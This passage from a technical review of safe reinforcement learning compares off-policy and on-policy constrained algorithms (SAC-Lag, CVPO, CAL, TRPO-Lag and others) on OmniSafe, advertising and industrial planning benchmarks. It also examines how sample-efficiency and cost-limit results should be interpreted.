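OmniSafe's off-policy and on-policy benchmarks share eight tasks and a cost limit of 25. The off-policy algorithms trained for three million steps on Humanoid and the navigation tasks, and for one million on the other speed tasks. The on-policy algorithms trained for ten million steps on every task. TRPO-Lag adds a learned multiplier to the on-policy algorithm TRPO.

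| Task | DDPG-Lag | TD3-Lag | SAC-Lag | CPO | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,271 (33.3) | 1,944 (63.3) | 1,897 (5.7) | 3,099 (14.1) | 3,042 (19.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,743 (0.3) | 2,741 (10.5) | 2,834 (0.0) | 2,786 (4.7) | 2,885 (9.0) |
| Hopper | 1,093 (15.0) | 929 (40.7) | 963 (20.2) | 1,714 (13.4) | 1,392 (11.2) |
| Humanoid | 2,060 (19.7) | 5,752 (10.7) | 5,940 (17.6) | 6,465 (0.2) | 6,551 (59.6) |
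| Swimmer | 13.2 (28.3) | 15.6 (13.3) | 11.0 (22.7) | 65.3 (18.2) | 81.2 (22.2) |
| Walker2d | 2,239 (33.4) | 2,996 (22.5) | 2,676 (30.7) | 2,075 (21.9) | 3,207 (15.0) |
| CarGoal | 22.8 (17.3) | 7.3 (33.8) | 10.8 (22.7) | 25.5 (43.3) | 27.0 (26.8) |
| PointGoal | 17.2 (20.3) | 25.3 (28.0) | 21.5 (19.2) | 20.5 (28.8) | 18.5 (23.0) |

SAC-Lag met the limit on seven of these tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lag on six each, DDPG-Lag on five and TD3-Lag on four. In this benchmark, learning from old data did not by itself make an algorithm worse at meeting the limit.

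SAC-Lag's data savings over TRPO-Lag varied by task. It earned at least 90% of TRPO-Lag's reward with a tenth of the data on HalfCheetah and three tenths on Humanoid, and it earned more reward than TRPO-Lag on PointGoal. But it reached only 62% of TRPO-Lag's reward on Ant, 40% on CarGoal and 14% on Swimmer.

The constraint only partly explains the poor result on Swimmer, where SAC earned 46 and TRPO earned 125 without any constraint. More training might close some of the gap on other tasks, but the off-policy benchmark stops at three million steps.

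The same benchmark is one of the few sources of results for DDPG-Lag. Across ten tasks, including two further ones in which a robot circles between boundaries, DDPG-Lag met the limit on seven, TD3-Lag on six and SAC-Lag on nine. DDPG-Lag's reward on Humanoid was about a third of the other two's, but the constraint was probably not the cause, because unconstrained DDPG earned even less (1,537 against DDPG-Lag's 2,060). Unconstrained DDPG also earned less than DDPG-Lag on Ant and Walker2d. DDPG-Lag inherits the base algorithm's weakness on these tasks. On CarGoal, however, it earned at least twice as much as either SAC-Lag or TD3-Lag.

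### CVPO

CVPO came closest to SGPC in the November 2026 comparison. Liu, Cen and colleagues introduced it in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and designed it to avoid any gradient updates of $\lambda$.

For each state in a replay batch, CVPO samples several actions from the current policy $\pi$ and reweights them:

$$q(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

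Here $\eta$ is a temperature, not a step size, and a higher value keeps the new weights closer to the old policy. The algorithm finds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ by solving a convex problem that maximises predicted reward while keeping the average predicted cost within the limit and the policy change small. It then trains the actor to imitate the reweighted actions, again limiting how far the actor may move. This step is supervised learning, so it does not use the critics' gradients.

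Suppose the policy samples three equally likely actions in a state, the limit is 20 and $\eta$ is fixed at 2:

| Action | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Weight at $\lambda = 0$ | Weight at $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | 71% | 13% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 26% | 59% |
| C | 6 | 10 | 4% | 28% |

The average predicted cost is 33.8 at $\lambda = 0$ and 19.8 at $\lambda = 0.25$, so the solution is just below 0.25. The next batch gets a new $\lambda$ that does not depend on past violations, so it cannot overshoot by accumulating them.

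CVPO still depends on the cost critic and on replayed states, so the policy can exceed its cost limit when the critic underestimates cost. Liu, Cen and colleagues call better estimates of future violations an important topic for later work.

They also prove a bound on the cost after one update, but it is very loose. Let $\delta$ be the largest average change in future cost, across all states, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 0.005 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, the bound allows the discounted cost to exceed its limit by about $1{,}090\,\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.01, that is an excess of about 11, while a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode is only about 2.5 after discounting.

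The practical results were better than the bound suggests. On five navigation tasks with ten seeds each, CVPO met the limit more reliably than versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG with a learned multiplier, and its reward stayed high. Liu, Cen and colleagues call those baselines SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag, but all three use PID updates, so their "SAC-Lag" corresponds to SAC-PID in the tables of Liu and colleagues.

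Over the last 20% of training, three quarters of CVPO's costs were below the limit. Liu, Cen and colleagues interpret this as satisfying the constraint in every state instead of only on average. That interpretation is too strong, because CVPO's update constrains only an average over the batch, and low costs in most measurements do not rule out high costs in particular states.

Their measurements after convergence also show that the on-policy baselines met the cost limit better than the off-policy ones, which is the most direct evidence against off-policy Lagrangian methods. OmniSafe's benchmarks do not show this pattern for SAC-Lag, so it may depend on the tasks, the PID settings or the implementation.

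In the 2026 comparison, CVPO met the limit on seven tasks and exceeded it by 0.1 on the eighth, but it earned about half of SAC-Lag's reward on Humanoid. Liu and colleagues changed CVPO's update frequency to match their other algorithms, which makes the comparison more even, but the new frequency may not suit CVPO.

### CAL and the number of updates

Wu and colleagues compared CAL, which combines a cautious cost estimate with a quadratic penalty, to five on-policy algorithms trained for five million steps. They report that CAL matched the reward of the best on-policy algorithm on each task with far less data. However, one of the five, interior-point policy optimization, earned more reward than CAL on several navigation tasks, though it was clearly worse on the speed tasks. None of the on-policy algorithms met the cost limit on every task.

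CAL also learned faster than SAC-PID, Worst-Case SAC and CVPO, but it made many more network updates per environment step. On HalfCheetah, for example, it made 40 per step and CVPO made 0.5.

To check whether this explained the difference, Wu and colleagues ran the algorithms with ratios of 1, 10 and 20 on Hopper and PointButton2. More updates raised the baselines' reward but did not help them meet the cost limit. This would be expected if the cost critic underestimates costs, because extra updates give the actor more chances to exploit the critic's errors before new data corrects them.

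The test makes it unlikely that CAL met the limit better only because it trained more. It also suggests that some of CAL's reward advantage on the other tasks may come from its higher ratio, since the baselines there mostly kept their lower defaults.

CAL's advertising trial, with its weekly policy updates, tested data reuse under harsher conditions. The algorithms learned from samples of past bidding records, which grew by 51.2 million a week. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues had each advertiser switch among the policies of the different algorithms. The table gives normalised payments, with the share of missed return targets in brackets:

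| Algorithm | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC | 0 (22.6%) | 25.6 (22.7%) |
| CVPO | 25.2 (21.4%) | 51.1 (20.5%) |
| SAC-PID | 29.7 (23.1%) | 58.2 (23.1%) |
| CUP | 59.5 (20.9%) | 95.8 (19.5%) |
| CAL | 208.7 (18.2%) | 226.4 (17.3%) |

CAL did best on both measures in both weeks. The size of its lead in payments is uncertain because Wu and colleagues normalised the figures to protect business data. The payment figure for Worst-Case SAC in week 3 is zero, but advertisers are unlikely to have paid nothing, so the normalisation probably subtracted a baseline. If so, CAL's 226 against CUP's 96 does not mean that CAL brought in 2.4 times as much money.

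CUP, the runner-up, is an on-policy algorithm, yet it collected more payments and missed fewer targets than three off-policy algorithms in a setting built around old data. Learning from a replay buffer was clearly not enough on its own to ensure better results.

### Planning problems outside robotics

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as when to switch power generators on, how to blend raw materials and when to service compressors. The table covers the eight environments in the paper's main results. An algorithm is Pareto-efficient in an environment if no other algorithm achieved both a higher reward and a lower cost there.

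| Algorithm | Type | Average cost within 25 | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG-Lag | Off-policy | 1 | 1 |
| SAC-PID | Off-policy | 1 | 3 |
| SAC-Lag | Off-policy | 2 | 4 |
| CPO | On-policy | 4 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lag | On-policy | 5 | 7 |

Ramanujam and colleagues also measured how far each policy was from the optimal one, which a commercial solver can find for these problems. TRPO-Lag came within 35% of the optimal reward while meeting the limit in three environments, SAC-Lag did so in one, and DDPG-Lag and SAC-PID did so in none.

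They suggest that replayed data do not match the current policy well enough for reliable cost estimates. The problems' many discrete decisions may also matter, because a slightly different action can start another production task or exceed the supply of a material, making the cost jump. DDPG-Lag and SAC-Lag train the actor on the slope of predicted cost, which is a poor guide near a jump. TRPO-Lag doesn't need that slope because it raises or lowers the probability of actions it has tried. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

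SAC-Lag's test cost also differed greatly from its training cost in the generator and battery environments, so a low cost at the end of training cannot safely replace evaluation in separate test episodes.

### What the efficiency figures measure

Liu, Cen and colleagues claim that CVPO is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy baselines. Their definition of sample efficiency counts constraint violations during training as well as steps, and the claim is based on the violations. CVPO accumulated 100 to 1,000 times less constraint cost than the baselines to reach the same reward.

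Kuznetsov (2024) similarly argues in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-Policy* that an algorithm which needs fewer samples also incurs fewer safety penalties. Kuznetsov reports that off-policy algorithms had better safety metrics than on-policy ones at equal performance.

An off-policy agent can incur less total cost during training and still end with a worse final policy. Suppose an on-policy agent trains for 10,000 episodes at an average cost of 20 per episode, and an off-policy agent trains for 1,000 episodes at an average cost of 40. If the limit is 25, only the on-policy agent respects it, but its total training cost is 200,000, compared with 40,000 for the off-policy agent. After training, the on-policy agent would incur less cost per episode.

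Off-policy methods can have fewer total unsafe events than on-policy methods even when both train for equally long. In the driving tests by Li and colleagues, PPO with a PID-updated multiplier had more than twice as many unsafe events as SAC-Lag over the same number of steps.

Comparing figures between papers is riskier, because tasks with the same name can differ. For instance, CAL's speed tasks limit speed to half of what an unconstrained PPO agent reaches, while Safety-Gymnasium limits the number of steps above a speed threshold. Wu and colleagues also used navigation tasks from the CVPO study that were modified to make training faster.

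Two papers that both use Safety-Gymnasium may still have run different tasks. On PointButton, Liu and colleagues report a reward of 12.0 for CPO after three million steps, while OmniSafe reports 4.0 after ten million. In Liu and colleagues' study, SAC-Lag earned a reward of 32.6 at a cost of 27. All four unconstrained on-policy algorithms in OmniSafe's benchmark earned less, at costs between 124 and 152. A constrained agent is unlikely to do so much better than unconstrained ones on the same task, so Liu and colleagues' task was probably easier. On CarGoal, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag also earned three to four times as much reward in their study as in OmniSafe's benchmark.

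Environment steps are the right unit for comparing algorithms when experience is slow to collect. At the 50 commands per second that Ha and colleagues sent to their walking robot, one million steps take 5.6 hours and ten million take 56 hours, without counting resets. In a fast simulator, the time spent on updates can matter more than the number of steps.

The most data-efficient algorithms lose some of their advantage when computation is counted. CVPO has to evaluate many actions and solve an optimisation problem at every update, and its designers acknowledge that this requires more computation. On navigation tasks, SGPC checks 64 candidate actions for each of 256 states, which takes 16,384 cost predictions per actor update, compared with 256 for SAC-Lag. CAL multiplies the number of updates. The CAL and SGPC papers compare algorithms by environment steps and not by computing time, so their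 results do not show which algorithm would reach a good policy first on the same computer.
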